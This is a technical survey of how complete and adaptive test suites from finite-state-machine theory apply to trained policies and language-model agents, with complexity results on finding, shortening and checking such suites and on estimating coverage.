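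Under Vaandrager and Melse's distance limit, every state of the real system can be reached from a known state in at most k inputs. The known states are those that common scenarios end in, usually with one input sequence for each state in the specification. For a network server whose learned model has 55 states and 13 inputs, setting k = 2 allows the real system to have up to 9,309 states.

Vaandrager and Melse prove that the original method's suite for k extra states already covers every system in the new class, and that the suites from two of its refinements, Wp and HSI, do too. For the server, a suite designed for two extra states therefore covers faulty systems with up to 9,254 extra states, provided that those states all lie within two inputs of the scenarios. The same suites also detect any system in which two scenarios lead to equivalent states when they should lead to different ones.

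The H, SPY and SPYH suites don't always have this wider guarantee. Vaandrager and Melse describe a faulty turnstile with five states, each reachable with at most one further input after one of the two scenarios, "do nothing" and "insert a coin". It passes all five SPYH tests but responds wrongly to *cpcp*, a test that SPYH leaves out.

To see whether real systems fit the new class, Vaandrager and colleagues examined 261 models of software that sets up secure network connections. The scenarios were common interactions, such as a completed handshake between client and server. In 252 models, every state was within three inputs of a state that the scenarios reached. These included a server with 66 states, of which the scenarios reached only 25. The other nine models needed four to six inputs.

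The two models that needed six inputs came from client software that should have disconnected after receiving a message out of order. Instead, it continued along a parallel chain of states and could still complete the handshake. Including the whole model required k = 6 because of the distant states, but the fault appeared within two inputs.

The evidence is probably biased towards small values of k. Researchers learned the models from the systems' responses, so the models would lack any state that the learning tests didn't reach. Also, 169 of the 261 models were versions of two software libraries. Vaandrager and Melse still list it as an open question how often faulty systems belong to the class for small k. They also cite experiments with a train speed monitor and an airbag controller, in which complete suites detected more planted faults than random testing, even when the faults pushed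 the system over the assumed limit on states.

For a customer-service agent, the scenarios could be points in its routine tasks, such as just after it has confirmed an address. With 20 types of message and k = 2, the tester has to try 8,420 strings of one to three messages at each point. For 50 such points, the total is 421,000 strings, not counting the inputs needed to identify the states reached.

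### Trained policies

Agents trained by trial, error and reward come closest to meeting the assumptions when they run in a simulator. *Learning from the Test* (2026), for example, presents a method for finding crashes and poor decisions in such agents. The method assumes that both the agent and its environment are deterministic.

A policy is the rule by which a trained agent chooses its actions. If the policy depends only on the current observation, nothing carries over between steps, so the agent has a single state. A complete test then presents each observation once. There can be too many observations for this to be practical, since even a black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels has 2^100, or about 10^30, possible versions.

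Testers can reduce this number by grouping inputs that the agent treats alike. *Testing and Learning Symbolic Finite State Machines* (2026) does this for systems that choose their moves by conditions on the input, such as whether a temperature is above 30 degrees. The tester uses a finite set of representative inputs, and a suite that is complete for the resulting finite machine is also complete for the original system. The tester needs a finite list that includes every condition the system uses. The code of ordinary software may provide this list, but a neural network comes without one, and its decision can change at a boundary that nobody has identified.

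A recurrent policy's memory is a list of numbers that the network updates at each step. A memory of 100 numbers with 32 bits each has 2^3200 possible values, which is a valid upper limit on the number of states but far too large to use.

The number of states that matter may be much smaller. *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2018) describes a way to compress a policy's memory and observations into discrete codes and extract a finite-state machine from them. For policies trained on six Atari games, the machines had surprisingly few memory states, and some policies made no significant use of memory.

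Those counts depend partly on the compression. In a later account of the method, *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2020), each unit of the code can be −1, 0 or 1. Ten units allow 59,049 codes, and more units can produce more states. The compressed machine is only nearly equivalent to the network, so a test suite that is complete for the machine can miss a fault in behaviour that the compression removed.

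An agent trained on a task with eight hidden states does not necessarily have eight states itself. In *When Does Reward Teach State?*, Allchin (2026) tested whether training produces such a match. He trained agents on tasks whose hidden finite-state machines he knew and checked at each step whether the network's internal values revealed the true state. The network failed this check for 86 of the 103 machines in which, as in the three-state example above, no input takes two different states to the same next state.

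Most of those agents also earned little reward, so ordinary performance tests would have given some warning. In rare cases, though, an agent earned high reward without encoding the state. So neither high reward nor the size of the task is a safe basis for choosing m.

### Language-model agents

A language-model agent carries text from one step to the next in its context, which the model reads before each action. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (pieces of words), a context of 1,000 tokens has about 10^4,699 possible versions. The context usually grows with each step, so the agent doesn't literally return to an earlier state. A specification that sends it "back to state 1" can hold only if the agent behaves the same way after different histories.

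The bound m therefore has to limit the number of groups of contexts, where all the contexts in a group lead to the same behaviour from then on. The tester can't find this number by watching the agent, for the same reason that observation can't give an upper bound on an environment's states. The inputs are also too numerous to test. A ten-token message has about 10^47 possible versions, and a suite that skips any of them could miss an agent that misbehaves only on that one.

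The reset is the easiest of the four assumptions to meet. A new conversation clears the context, although the tester also has to clear any files or stored memories. To keep the agent unchanged, the tester has to fix the version of both the model and the program around it. Determinism is harder, because testers often can't turn off the model's randomness.

However, the program around the model can be a small machine. *MarkovSim* (2026) describes an agent for engineering simulations whose workflow is an explicit finite-state machine. When the agent carries out a plan, it generates an operation and verifies it. If the check fails, the agent refines the operation and verifies it again. If the check succeeds, the program records the step and moves to the next.

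A tester can apply the complete method to this program by replacing the model with prepared responses, as *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* proposes for tests of agent software. The program is then deterministic if its other parts are, and the tester chooses the model's responses along with the other inputs. With four states and four types of input, n³ × d is only 256. The suite would detect an error that a tour might miss, in which the program moves to the wrong state after a refinement and skips verification.

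If the program logs its current state, the log can serve as a status message. The log has to include everything that affects later behaviour, such as the current step number as well as the label "verification". A pass applies only to the workflow program, not to the model's operations.

### Learning a machine from the agent

When there is no specification machine, the tester can try to learn one from the agent. In active automata learning, a program sends the agent chosen input sequences and builds a machine, called a hypothesis, that reproduces the agent's responses. It then treats the hypothesis as a specification and tests the agent against it. A failed test shows where the hypothesis is wrong, and the program uses that test to improve the hypothesis. If the agent passes a complete suite, learning stops, and the hypothesis is correct as long as the bound on states and the other assumptions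 hold.

*Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, to recognise strings that follow simple rules. It then learned a finite-state machine from each network, with a limit of 30 seconds. The learned machine was often exactly the one that defined the rule. For six of the rules, the transformers stayed accurate on strings much longer than the training length of 32 symbols.

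A less successful case shows why setting m close to n is risky. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2017) reports on a network trained to recognise simple email addresses, which made no errors on 40,000 training or 2,000 test examples. The learning program quickly found strings that the network misclassified, such as "25.net", which has no @ sign. After 400 seconds, the program still had not produced a machine that represented the network properly. The network had learned a far more elaborate rule than the task required, so a suite based on the number of states in the correct rule would not have guaranteed coverage.

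The learned machine describes what the agent does, whether or not that behaviour is correct. To find misbehaviour, the tester has to compare the machine with a requirement, such as "never pay a refund before a manager approves it". Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis proposed making this comparison during learning, a method they called black-box checking. *Probabilistic Black-Box Checking via Active MDP Learning* (2023) explains the steps for a deterministic system and extends the method to systems that behave randomly.

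After building each hypothesis, the program searches it for an input sequence that breaks the requirement and runs any it finds on the real system. If the system also breaks the requirement, the tester has found a fault. Otherwise the hypothesis was wrong, and the program uses the result to improve it. If no sequence breaks the requirement in the hypothesis, the program tests whether the hypothesis matches the system. The tests are adaptive, but this last stage can use a complete suite for the current hypothesis.

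Checking early hypotheses can greatly reduce the work of finding faults. *Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Checking for Fast Bug Detection* (2025) reports that, where the full model could be learned, black-box checking found violations with 3.4 percent of the queries needed to learn that model first and check it afterwards. To show that there are no faults, the tester still has to finish learning and run a complete suite with a justified bound.

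Even a small share of the queries may be too many for a slow agent. *Learning Correct Behavior from Examples* (2026) argues that testers can't query an agent thousands of times when it operates real user interfaces. The paper's method builds a model from two to ten recorded runs and separates essential steps from optional ones, so a new run can differ from the recorded ones and still pass.

*Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) also uses recorded runs. It builds a compact machine in milliseconds from the order of the recorded steps, then uses it to predict an agent's next step, predict failures and stop runs early. On all eight datasets, a workflow memory based on these machines beat an existing method. The machines are small because they summarise only the recorded steps. If an agent deletes a customer's account only after a message that no recorded customer sent, neither the message nor the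 deletion appears in the machine. The machine's number of states therefore can't serve as the bound m.

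## Why finding, shortening and checking a suite is hard

Even with a justified bound on the class, a complete suite may be impractical to obtain. It may have to be extremely long, as it is for combination locks, or a short one may exist that nobody knows how to construct. A tester may also have no quick way to shorten a suite that is longer than necessary, or to check that a finished suite covers the class. These difficulties don't always occur together. For environments with two-way moves, short scripts exist and almost any long random script works, but checking a particular script against every environment with 20 states could take billions of years.

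### Blocking sequences

A class that allows one-way moves includes the combination locks, so a script that visits every state must be exponentially long. Yannakakis describes a weaker goal that much shorter scripts can meet, which is to use every exit of at least one node. A script that does this in every directed graph with n nodes and d numbered exits per node, from any starting node, is called a blocking sequence. The node can differ from graph to graph.

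If each node has two exits, the script can send the walker through exit 1 n times and then through exit 2 once. Before the last move, the walker has made n + 1 visits to nodes, counting the start, so it has begun to repeat its path. It is therefore on a node it already left by exit 1, and it now leaves by exit 2.

For three exits, the tester repeats that script n times and then runs it once more with the 2 changed to 3. With two nodes, this gives 112, 112, 113. The walker begins the last round on the same node as an earlier round, so just before the final move it reaches the same node as it did at that point in the earlier round. It has already left that node by exits 1 and 2, and it now takes exit 3.

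With n nodes, each additional exit multiplies the length by n + 1, so d exits need (n + 1)^(d−1) steps. For ten nodes, that is 121 steps with three exits and about 6.1 × 10^19 with twenty.

Random scripts do far better when there are many exits. A script fails only if the walker leaves at least one exit of every node unused. There are d^n ways to choose one exit per node, and a random walker avoids the chosen exits with a probability of 1 − 1/d at each step. There are also at most n^(dn+1) combinations of graph and starting node. For a random script of T steps, the average number of failures is therefore at most

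d^n × n^(dn+1) × (1 − 1/d)^T.

This falls below one when T is roughly d²n × ln n. For ten nodes and twenty exits, 9,608 steps are enough for a blocking sequence to exist. With another 270 steps, the chance that a random script fails anywhere is less than one in a million.

Almost every script of about 10,000 steps therefore works, but the simple rule produces a script of 6.1 × 10^19 steps. Yannakakis lists as an open question whether a deterministic construction can produce a script of polynomial length, meaning a length limited by a fixed power of n and d.

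### A substitute for a reset

A blocking sequence can replace the reliable reset that complete suites for agents usually need. Suppose the specification machine has n states, each reachable from every other, and a suite exposes every faulty agent with at most n states if the tester resets the agent before each test. Without a reset, the tester can end each test with inputs that return the specification to its initial state. A correct agent also returns to its initial state, but a faulty one may end up in a different state without the tester noticing.

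The agent's states correspond to nodes and the extended tests to exits, because an extended test always takes a deterministic agent from a given state to the same next state. If the tester runs the tests in the order given by a blocking sequence, there will be at least one state from which the agent has run every test. The results from that state are the same as if the tester had reset the agent to it before each test. If all the outputs are correct, the agent therefore behaves like the specification. The tester doesn't need to know which state this is.

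This explains why the number of exits matters. The three-state machine used earlier to illustrate complete suites has seven tests. For these, the simple rule gives a sequence of 4^6 = 4,096 tests, while a random order needs 195. With ten states and 100 tests, the simple rule gives about 10^103 tests and a random order about 234,000. A deterministic construction of polynomial length would give every specification machine without a reset a checking sequence of polynomial length.

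Lee and Yannakakis's randomised algorithm produces such a checking sequence with high probability. In each round, it picks a random move of the specification and takes the specification to the state where that move begins. It then either checks the agent's state directly or makes the move first and checks the state it leads to. The sequence's length grows as dn⁴ log n, compared with dn³ for machines with a reset. For almost all specifications, dn times a power of log n is enough.

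A perfect checking sequence shows that the agent matches the specification and which state it ends in. Even so, it can't always show that the agent started in the right state, because without a reset the tester may be unable to return to the starting state and test it again.

### Replacing random choices with a generator

A pseudorandom generator turns a short random string, called a seed, into a much longer string that programs of a certain kind can't distinguish from a random one. In the early 1990s, Noam Nisan constructed one for programs that have little memory and read the string only once.

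The generator starts with a random string x of about log n bits and several randomly chosen hash functions, which are rules for scrambling strings. With one function, h₁, it outputs x and then h₁(x). A second function, h₂, doubles the length again:

x, h₁(x), h₂(x), h₁(h₂(x)).

Each additional function scrambles x, and the construction so far is then applied to the result. About log n functions are enough for an output of polynomial length, and each takes about log n bits to describe, so the seed has about log² n bits. The second half of the output depends entirely on the same x as the first half, but a program with little memory can't remember enough about the first half to notice.

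*taking passes at np versus l* (2011) gives the theorem in terms of finite-state machines. A seed of ℓ² bits produces ℓ × 2^(cℓ) bits, where c is a constant. When any machine with at most 2^(cℓ) states reads these bits, the probabilities of its final states differ in total by at most 2^(−cℓ) from those for truly random bits.

A walker in a building with n rooms is a machine of this kind. To check whether the walker reaches a given room, the machine only has to track the current room and whether the walker has already visited the target. A long enough random script visits every room from every start with high probability, so the generator's output must do the same for most seeds. The seeds that work may differ between buildings, so the tester joins the outputs of all the seeds into one long script that works for every building.

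There are 2^O(log² n) = n^O(log n) seeds, so the script's length is also n^O(log n). The generator gives blocking sequences of similar length if d is at most a fixed power of n. Some node gets at least 1/n of the walker's visits, and a random walker that leaves a node often enough will almost certainly use all its exits. A small machine can check this for one node and one exit at a time.

This is much shorter than an exponential script but still too long. Ignoring the constants, n^(log₂ n) is about 2,100 for ten nodes, 1.9 × 10^13 for a hundred and 7.9 × 10^29 for a thousand, while n³ is only 10^9 for a thousand nodes. Reingold's construction gives a script of polynomial length when moves are two-way, because it uses the structure of the graph instead of treating the walker as an arbitrary small machine.

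### Whether randomness saves memory

Nisan's generator was also a step towards answering the more general question of whether random numbers let a program use less memory. L is the class of yes-or-no problems that a deterministic program can solve with memory proportional to log n, where n is the size of the input. BPL is the class of yes-or-no problems that a program that uses random numbers can solve in polynomial time with the same amount of memory, answering correctly with a probability of at least 2/3.

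*Simulating Space Bounded Read-k PTMs with Space Bounded Read-Once PTMs* (Cheng, Huang and Wu, 2026) reviews progress in reducing the memory used to solve BPL problems without randomness. Trying all of Nisan's seeds solves every problem in BPL with memory proportional to log² n. Saks and Zhou reduced this to log^(3/2) n in the 1990s, and Hoza reduced it slightly further in 2021.

In October 2026, OpenAI proved that L = BPL, so these programs can do without randomness by using at most a constant factor more memory. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) lists the proof among 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released together. According to *Complexity and Lean* (Computational Complexity, 2026), OpenAI later released a version in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

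The theorem doesn't by itself give testers a shorter script, because it concerns a program that receives its whole input, such as a map of the graph, while a fixed script has to work without a map of the environment. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) lists among the proof's ingredients the configuration graph, which shows how the simulated program can move between its possible configurations. A tester who has a map can already find a route to every reachable state by ordinary search.

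For that, the tester needs a hitting set, a list of strings chosen in advance such that every small machine that accepts a reasonable share of random strings also accepts at least one on the list. A polynomial-size list with low enough error would give universal scripts and blocking sequences of polynomial length, because the tester could join the strings end to end. Cheng and colleagues describe OpenAI's result as a deterministic simulation that also estimates the probability of acceptance, which isn't the same as a hitting set. L = BPL therefore doesn't settle Yannakakis's question about blocking sequences.

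### Fixed tests for a machine the tester already knows

Finding a fixed test can be difficult even when the tester has only one machine and knows all its moves. Yannakakis reports that deciding whether a machine has a distinguishing sequence, a fixed test that identifies its starting state, is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with polynomial memory, however long it takes, and a PSPACE-complete problem is at least as hard as any other in the class. Computer scientists expect PSPACE-complete problems to need more than polynomial time, but nobody has proved it.

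A computer can decide whether an adaptive test exists in time proportional to dn log n. If one exists, it needs at most about n² inputs.

Fixed sequences are harder to find than adaptive ones because some inputs merge states. If two possible starting states have produced the same outputs so far, and the next input takes them to the same state with the same output, no later input can tell them apart. An adaptive tester can choose each input to suit the states that the outputs so far have left possible. In a fixed sequence, the same input must avoid merging states in every group that the earlier outputs might have left. A search for the sequence has to keep track of all these groups, and the number of combinations grows exponentially.

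When a system can respond to the same input in more than one way, adaptive tests can be harder to find than fixed ones. Deciding whether a fixed test can succeed whatever responses the system gives is still PSPACE-complete. For adaptive tests the problem is EXPTIME-complete, so it provably needs exponential time in the worst case. An adaptive plan has to include a reply to every response the system might give. The problem can be solved in polynomial time if the input and output together always reveal the next state.

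### Checking a suite

One missed environment is enough to show that a suite is incomplete. Anyone given a description of that environment can run the suite on it and confirm the failure.

Checking whether a sequence is a universal traversal sequence and checking whether a suite is m-complete are both in coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have short, easily checked proofs. For example, a faulty machine with m states that passes every test proves that the suite is not m-complete. A "yes" answer may have no equally short proof.

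Brute force can still check small classes. The existence proof for ten rooms with three exits each used a bound of up to 10^31 combinations of building and starting room, but that number includes one-way passages and counts the same building many times under different room names. With only two-way passages, the 30 exits can be paired in 29 × 27 × ... × 3 × 1 ways, or about 6.2 × 10^15. Multiplying by the ten starting rooms and dividing by the 10! ways to name the rooms gives about 17 billion cases. At a million cases per second, a program would check them all in just under five hours. For 20 rooms, the same calculation gives about 2.4 × 10^23 cases, which would take 7.6 billion years.

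A problem in coNP can still be easy to solve. With two exits per node, for instance, a script fails to block only if there is a graph in which the walker always leaves each node by the same exit. A script that fails in this way must consist of a beginning followed by a repeating pattern, with a combined length of at most n. A computer can therefore check a script by trying every possible length of the beginning and the pattern, which is fewer than n² pairs of lengths. Covering arrays of low strength are also easy to check. For ten yes/no settings and strength 3, there are only 960 combinations of values to look for.

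Checking whether other suites cover every environment is provably as hard as any problem in coNP. Suppose each environment has k yes/no settings and each test works only under certain conditions. With k = 3, one test might need a failed network and a guest customer, another a working network and read-only access, and a third a registered customer and write access. Together they cover six of the eight environments. They miss the one with a failed network, a registered customer and read-only access, and the one with a working network, a guest customer and write access.

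Finding such a gap is equivalent to 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false values satisfies every clause in a formula. One such clause is "x is true, or y is false, or z is true", which fails only when x is false, y is true and z is false. The tester can replace each clause with a test that works only under the three settings that make the clause fail. An environment that all the tests miss is then an assignment that satisfies every clause. The suite is complete exactly when no such assignment exists, so checking suites of this kind is coNP-complete.

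A proof of completeness for universal traversal sequences would have to encode any such formula in a script. Whether this is possible appears to be an open question.

### Shortening a suite

A tester who runs the same suite on every new version of an agent has good reason to remove tests that add no coverage. Finding the smallest suite that keeps all the coverage is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem whose "yes" answers have short, easily checked proofs. The hardness proof uses set cover, the problem of finding the fewest sets in a given collection that together contain every item on a list.

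Shortening a test suite is hard even if every environment has two states and every test is a single action, because any set cover problem can be turned into a problem of this kind. The conversion uses one environment for each item and one action for each set. In the environment for item e, action j turns on a lamp if set j contains e and does nothing otherwise. The smallest suite that lights the lamp in every environment then corresponds to the smallest set cover.

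The greedy algorithm that builds covering arrays also works here. It always picks the test that covers the most remaining items. Suppose there are N items and the best suite has k tests. These k tests cover everything, so at least one of them covers 1/k or more of whatever remains. After t picks, at most N × (1 − 1/k)^t items are left, which is less than one when t reaches k × ln N. So the greedy suite is at most about ln N times as large as the best one. For 1,024 environments, that is a factor of about seven.

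The greedy algorithm can come close to this limit. For example, suppose 14 environments are split into groups of two, four and eight. Two tests cover all 14 if each covers a different half of every group. If there is also a test for each whole group, the greedy algorithm picks the test that covers eight environments, then those that cover four and two, so it uses three tests instead of two. With nine such groups, or 1,022 environments, it uses nine tests, although two would still be enough. In 2014, Dinur and Steurer proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a factor noticeably better than ln N unless P = NP, meaning that every problem in NP has a polynomial-time algorithm.

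A tour that uses every move of a known machine is much easier to shorten. If every state has as many moves in as out, and all the states are connected, a tour can use each move exactly once. This is why six inputs are enough to try all six moves of the three-state machine. If some states are unbalanced, the tour has to repeat moves. Finding the fewest repetitions is a network flow problem that can be solved in polynomial time.

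Small changes to the goal can remove this advantage. According to Yannakakis, a computer can efficiently minimise the number of paths needed to visit every state, but not their total length. Minimising the length is related to the travelling salesman problem, because the tester no longer has to use every move and must find the best order for visiting the states.

Variables also make the problem hard. Suppose one step of a workflow sets a counter to 0 and a later step is possible only when the counter equals 1. A path through the workflow diagram may include both steps but be impossible to run. The tester can avoid such paths by redrawing the diagram with a separate state for each combination of original state and variable values. Each original step then appears many times, and the tester has to cover at least one copy of it.

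Yannakakis gives the copies the same colour. Finding the fewest paths that together include every colour is at least as hard as set cover, and finding one path with as many colours as possible is also hard. A computer can efficiently find a path with at least a given number of colours if that number is small and fixed. If the workflow consists of nested modules and has no variables, an algorithm by Mosk-Aoyama and Yannakakis covers every move with at most the minimum number of tests multiplied by the nesting depth, so a workflow with three levels gets at most three times the minimum.

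Finding the best single path is hard because any 3-SAT formula can be turned into a path problem. The formula's variables are laid out in a row, and a path takes either a "true" or a "false" branch at each one. Each clause has its own colour, and a branch passes through a state of that colour for every clause it satisfies. Some path then visits every colour exactly when the formula has a solution.

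Chatterjee, de Alfaro and Majumdar proved in *The Complexity of Coverage* (2008) that one problem of this kind, maximising the number of coverage goals reached, is NP-complete for deterministic systems and PSPACE-complete for nondeterministic ones. In a nondeterministic system, the tester doesn't control every move, so a good plan may have to depend on the system's responses.

### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

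NP-hardness doesn't show how much time a problem needs. To estimate that time, researchers long relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed in 1999. ETH states that there is a constant ε > 0 such that no algorithm solves every 3-SAT formula with n variables in time proportional to 2^(εn). If ETH is true, reductions from 3-SAT imply that many other problems also need exponential time.

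In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted ETH. OpenAI's paper has the title *The exponential time hypothesis is false*, and Anthropic's is *A 2^o(n) time algorithm for 3-SAT*. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time as

2^O(n log log n / √(log n)).

The exponent grows more slowly than n, which is enough to refute ETH. But it grows faster than n^(1−ε) for every ε > 0, so the improvement is small. The algorithms also count the satisfying assignments, so they can count the environments that a suite misses if each of its tests depends on three settings.

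But they are far too slow to use. In *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, Majdoddin (2026) estimates that, for general 3-SAT formulas, Anthropic's algorithm would become faster than the best earlier ones at about 2^(2.2 × 10^12) variables. Majdoddin's improvements lower this to 2^(8.6 × 10^9). The main version of OpenAI's algorithm tries every assignment for formulas with fewer than about 2^(1.09 × 10^10) variables. The observable universe has only about 2^266 atoms. In an interview in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), Impagliazzo expected no immediate consequences for almost all people.

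In theory, the change extends beyond 3-SAT. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) explains that the refutation also implies subexponential algorithms for problems such as vertex cover and k-set cover. Vertex cover is the special case of shortening a suite in which exactly two tests cover each item. The argument doesn't obviously extend to problems in which the parts of a solution must be connected. The natural way to express connectedness in a formula needs about n log n variables, and the new running time is not subexponential in n with that many variables.

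Running-time estimates based on ETH are therefore no longer justified, but Brunner and colleagues show that slightly weaker versions follow from the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH), which Stearns and Hunt proposed in 1990. SH says that for every constant ε > 0, no algorithm can solve satisfiability for all formulas of length L in time 2^(L^(1−ε)). The new algorithms don't contradict it. The table compares the running times that the two hypotheses rule out, leaving out polynomial factors. Here o(n) stands for any function that grows more slowly than n.

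| Problem | Ruled out by ETH | Ruled out by SH |
|---|---|---|
| 3-SAT with n variables | 2^o(n) | 2^O(n^(1−ε)) |
| Choosing the fewest of n tests when exactly two cover each item | 2^o(n) | 2^O(n^(1−ε)) |
| Finding a round trip that visits each of n cells of a flat grid once | 2^o(√n) | 2^O(n^(1/2−ε)) |

Brunner and colleagues also give a general rule. Suppose a polynomial-time reduction turns a 3-SAT formula of size s, counting variables and clauses, into a problem of size at most about s^b. SH then rules out algorithms that solve that problem in time 2^O(N^(1/b−ε)), where N is the problem's size. The reduction from 3-SAT to coloured paths produces a machine whose size is proportional to the formula's, so b = 1. If SH is true, finding a path with the most colours therefore takes nearly exponential time in the worst case.

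The NP-, coNP- and PSPACE-completeness results don't depend on ETH or SH, so the refutation doesn't affect them. It also didn't resolve whether P = NP, and Fortnow wrote that none of the results OpenAI released in early October brought an answer closer. That question was still open in late November, when Anthropic's Claude proved Valiant's conjecture, an algebraic counterpart to it, as NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* reported.

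If P = NP, then polynomial-time algorithms exist for finding the smallest suite and for checking a universal script. If those algorithms were fast enough in practice, testers could draw random scripts and check them until one passed. But a suite for every ten-state lock with four actions would still have to contain every possible code, because that minimum comes from counting the locks and doesn't depend on whether P = NP.

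## Choosing between fixed, random and adaptive tests

A tester who can't run a complete fixed suite, or can't prove that a suite is complete, can choose tests at random or choose each test based on the results so far. The table compares the three methods on four tasks. The random tester accepts up to a 1 percent chance of missing something.

| Task | Fixed | Random | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run an agent in each of 1,000 environments | 1,000 runs | 11,500 runs | 1,000 runs |
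| Cover every pair of values among ten yes/no settings | 6 runs | 35 runs | 6 runs |
| Visit all ten rooms of an unknown building with three exits per room | 61,800 steps | 4,200 steps | 30 steps |
| Open an unknown ten-state lock with four actions and labelled states | 2.4 million actions | 10.9 million actions | 144 actions |

When the tester sets up the environments, a fixed list avoids repeats and adapting has no advantage. In an unknown building, a walker who recognises the rooms and sees which door it came in by can explore all 15 passages by walking each at most twice. The fixed script is much longer, at 61,800 steps, because it has to work in every such building, although shorter scripts may exist. Random steps only have to work in the building at hand, but a walker who can't recognise the rooms never learns whether it missed one.

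### What a run of random passes shows

Suppose a tester draws 300 environments at random and the agent passes in all of them. An agent that fails 1 percent of the time would pass all 300 with probability 0.99^300, or about 5 percent. The tester can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 percent. In general, n passes in a row give an upper limit of about 3/n on the failure rate at the same confidence level, however many environments the class contains.

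The limit applies only to the distribution that the tester sampled. If an agent always fails in one of 1,000 equally likely environments, there is a 74 percent chance that 300 random draws won't include that environment. The tester's conclusion is still correct, because the failure rate is only 0.1 percent. But if a fifth of customers later use the agent in that environment, it will fail a fifth of the time.

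Random draws are an expensive way to cover a whole list. When only one of the 1,000 environments is missing, finding it takes another 1,000 draws on average. When two are missing, the next new one takes 500. Adding up all the stages gives

1,000 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/1,000) ≈ 7,485 draws.

After 1,000 draws, about 368 environments have still not appeared. This is the coupon collector's problem, named after people who try to complete a set of cards by buying them unseen.

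Sampling also adds noise to comparisons. If two agents each pass in 90 percent of environments, their measured pass rates can differ by eight percentage points when each runs on its own sample of 100. Running both on a fixed list of the whole class removes this error and leaves only the agents' own randomness. However, a fixed list gives no information about environments outside the class, while a random sample from real use may include some that the tester never thought to list.

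### What adapting saves

Adaptive tests save the most when the right next input depends on something the tester can observe. For example, a machine might contain a dial with 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 or 13 positions. The dial starts at its first position and is either sound or faulty. Input *a* turns the dial by one position and lights a lamp whose colour shows how many positions the dial has. Input *b* reveals whether the dial is sound if it is at its last position, but permanently jams the machine if it is at any other.

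An adaptive tester presses *a* once, sees which of the six dials it is, turns it to its last position and presses *b*. This takes at most 13 inputs. A fixed test must keep turning the dial until all six possible dials would be at their last positions at the same time, which first happens after 30,029 turns. With the final *b*, it needs 30,030 inputs, although the machine has only 83 states.

Lee and Yannakakis (1994), in *Testing finite-state machines*, found the same exponential gap in tests that identify a machine's starting state. *Active Automata Learning with Adaptive Distinguishing Sequences* (2019) credits the limit of about n² inputs for adaptive tests to Rystsov's 1976 proof. This limit applies when the machine may start in any state. If the tester has already narrowed the starting state down to a few, as with the dials, the 2019 author knew of only exponential general limits.

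Adaptive tests have the same advantage when a tester must bring a machine into a known state without a reset. In *Adaptive Homing is in P*, Kushik and Yevtushenko (2015) consider machines that may respond to an input in several ways, but where the current state, the input and the response together determine the next state. The shortest fixed sequence that brings such a machine into a known state can be exponentially long, and deciding whether one exists is PSPACE-complete. They give a polynomial-time algorithm that constructs an adaptive plan whenever one exists.

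Adaptive testing makes agents harder to compare, because each agent may face different tests. Saving the tests and giving them to every agent doesn't make the comparison fair. If a tester searches for cases that agent A fails and then gives the same cases to agent B, A scores close to zero because of how the tester chose the cases.

### Coverage estimates in place of a guarantee

When nobody can list everything that an agent might do, testers can estimate how much they haven't seen. AgentAssay, the framework by Bhardwaj, does this for decision paths, the sequences of actions and tool calls in an agent's runs. It borrows a formula called Chao1, which ecologists use to estimate the number of species in an area. If the runs contain d different paths, of which f₁ appear exactly once and f₂ exactly twice, the estimated total is

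d + f₁² / (2f₂).

Suppose 60 runs follow 20 different paths, of which eight appear once and four appear twice. The estimated total is 20 + 64/8 = 28 paths, so the tester has covered about 71 percent. If the next run follows a new path, the estimated total rises to 31 and estimated coverage falls to 67 percent, even though the tester has now seen 21 paths.

The estimate fails when rare paths never appear. Suppose an agent follows ten common paths in 99.9 percent of runs and one of 1,000 rare paths in the other 0.1 percent. There is a 74 percent chance that 300 runs contain only the common paths, each about 30 times. No path then appears exactly once, so the formula adds nothing to the ten observed paths, and the estimated coverage is 100 percent when the true figure is 1 percent. If one rare path appears once, f₂ is still zero and the formula is undefined.

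The Good–Turing method estimates how likely the next run is to show an unseen path, rather than how many unseen paths there are. It divides f₁ by the number of runs, which gives 8/60, or 13 percent, for the 60 runs above. *STADS* (2018), which treats software testing as a search for new species, uses this figure as an upper limit on the risk from undiscovered errors if no test has exposed one yet, because a first error would itself be something new. In the example with 1,000 rare paths, Good–Turing gives a risk of zero when the true probability is 0.1 percent. The difference is small, but it matters if one of the rare paths deletes a customer's account. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) also warns that Good–Turing estimates vary greatly from sample to sample, although they are right on average.

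Both estimates depend on when two runs count as the same path. In AgentAssay, one extra search makes a new path, so almost every run of a long task may be unique. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) avoids a similar problem by grouping language models' answers by meaning before counting them.

AgentAssay scores state coverage as 1 − e^(−s/λ), where s is the number of different states seen and λ is the number the tester expects. If λ is 50, seeing 50 states gives a score of 63 percent whether the agent has 60 states or 60,000. The score measures progress against the tester's expectation, so it doesn't correct for an expectation that is too low.

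AgentAssay runs each test many times and calculates a 95 percent confidence interval for the pass rate. The verdict is "pass" if the whole interval is at or above the required rate, "fail" if it is all below, and "inconclusive" otherwise. If the required rate is 85 percent and an agent passes 45 of 50 runs, the interval is about 79 to 96 percent, so the verdict is "inconclusive". At the same 90 percent pass rate, 100 runs are still too few for a pass, but 200 are enough.

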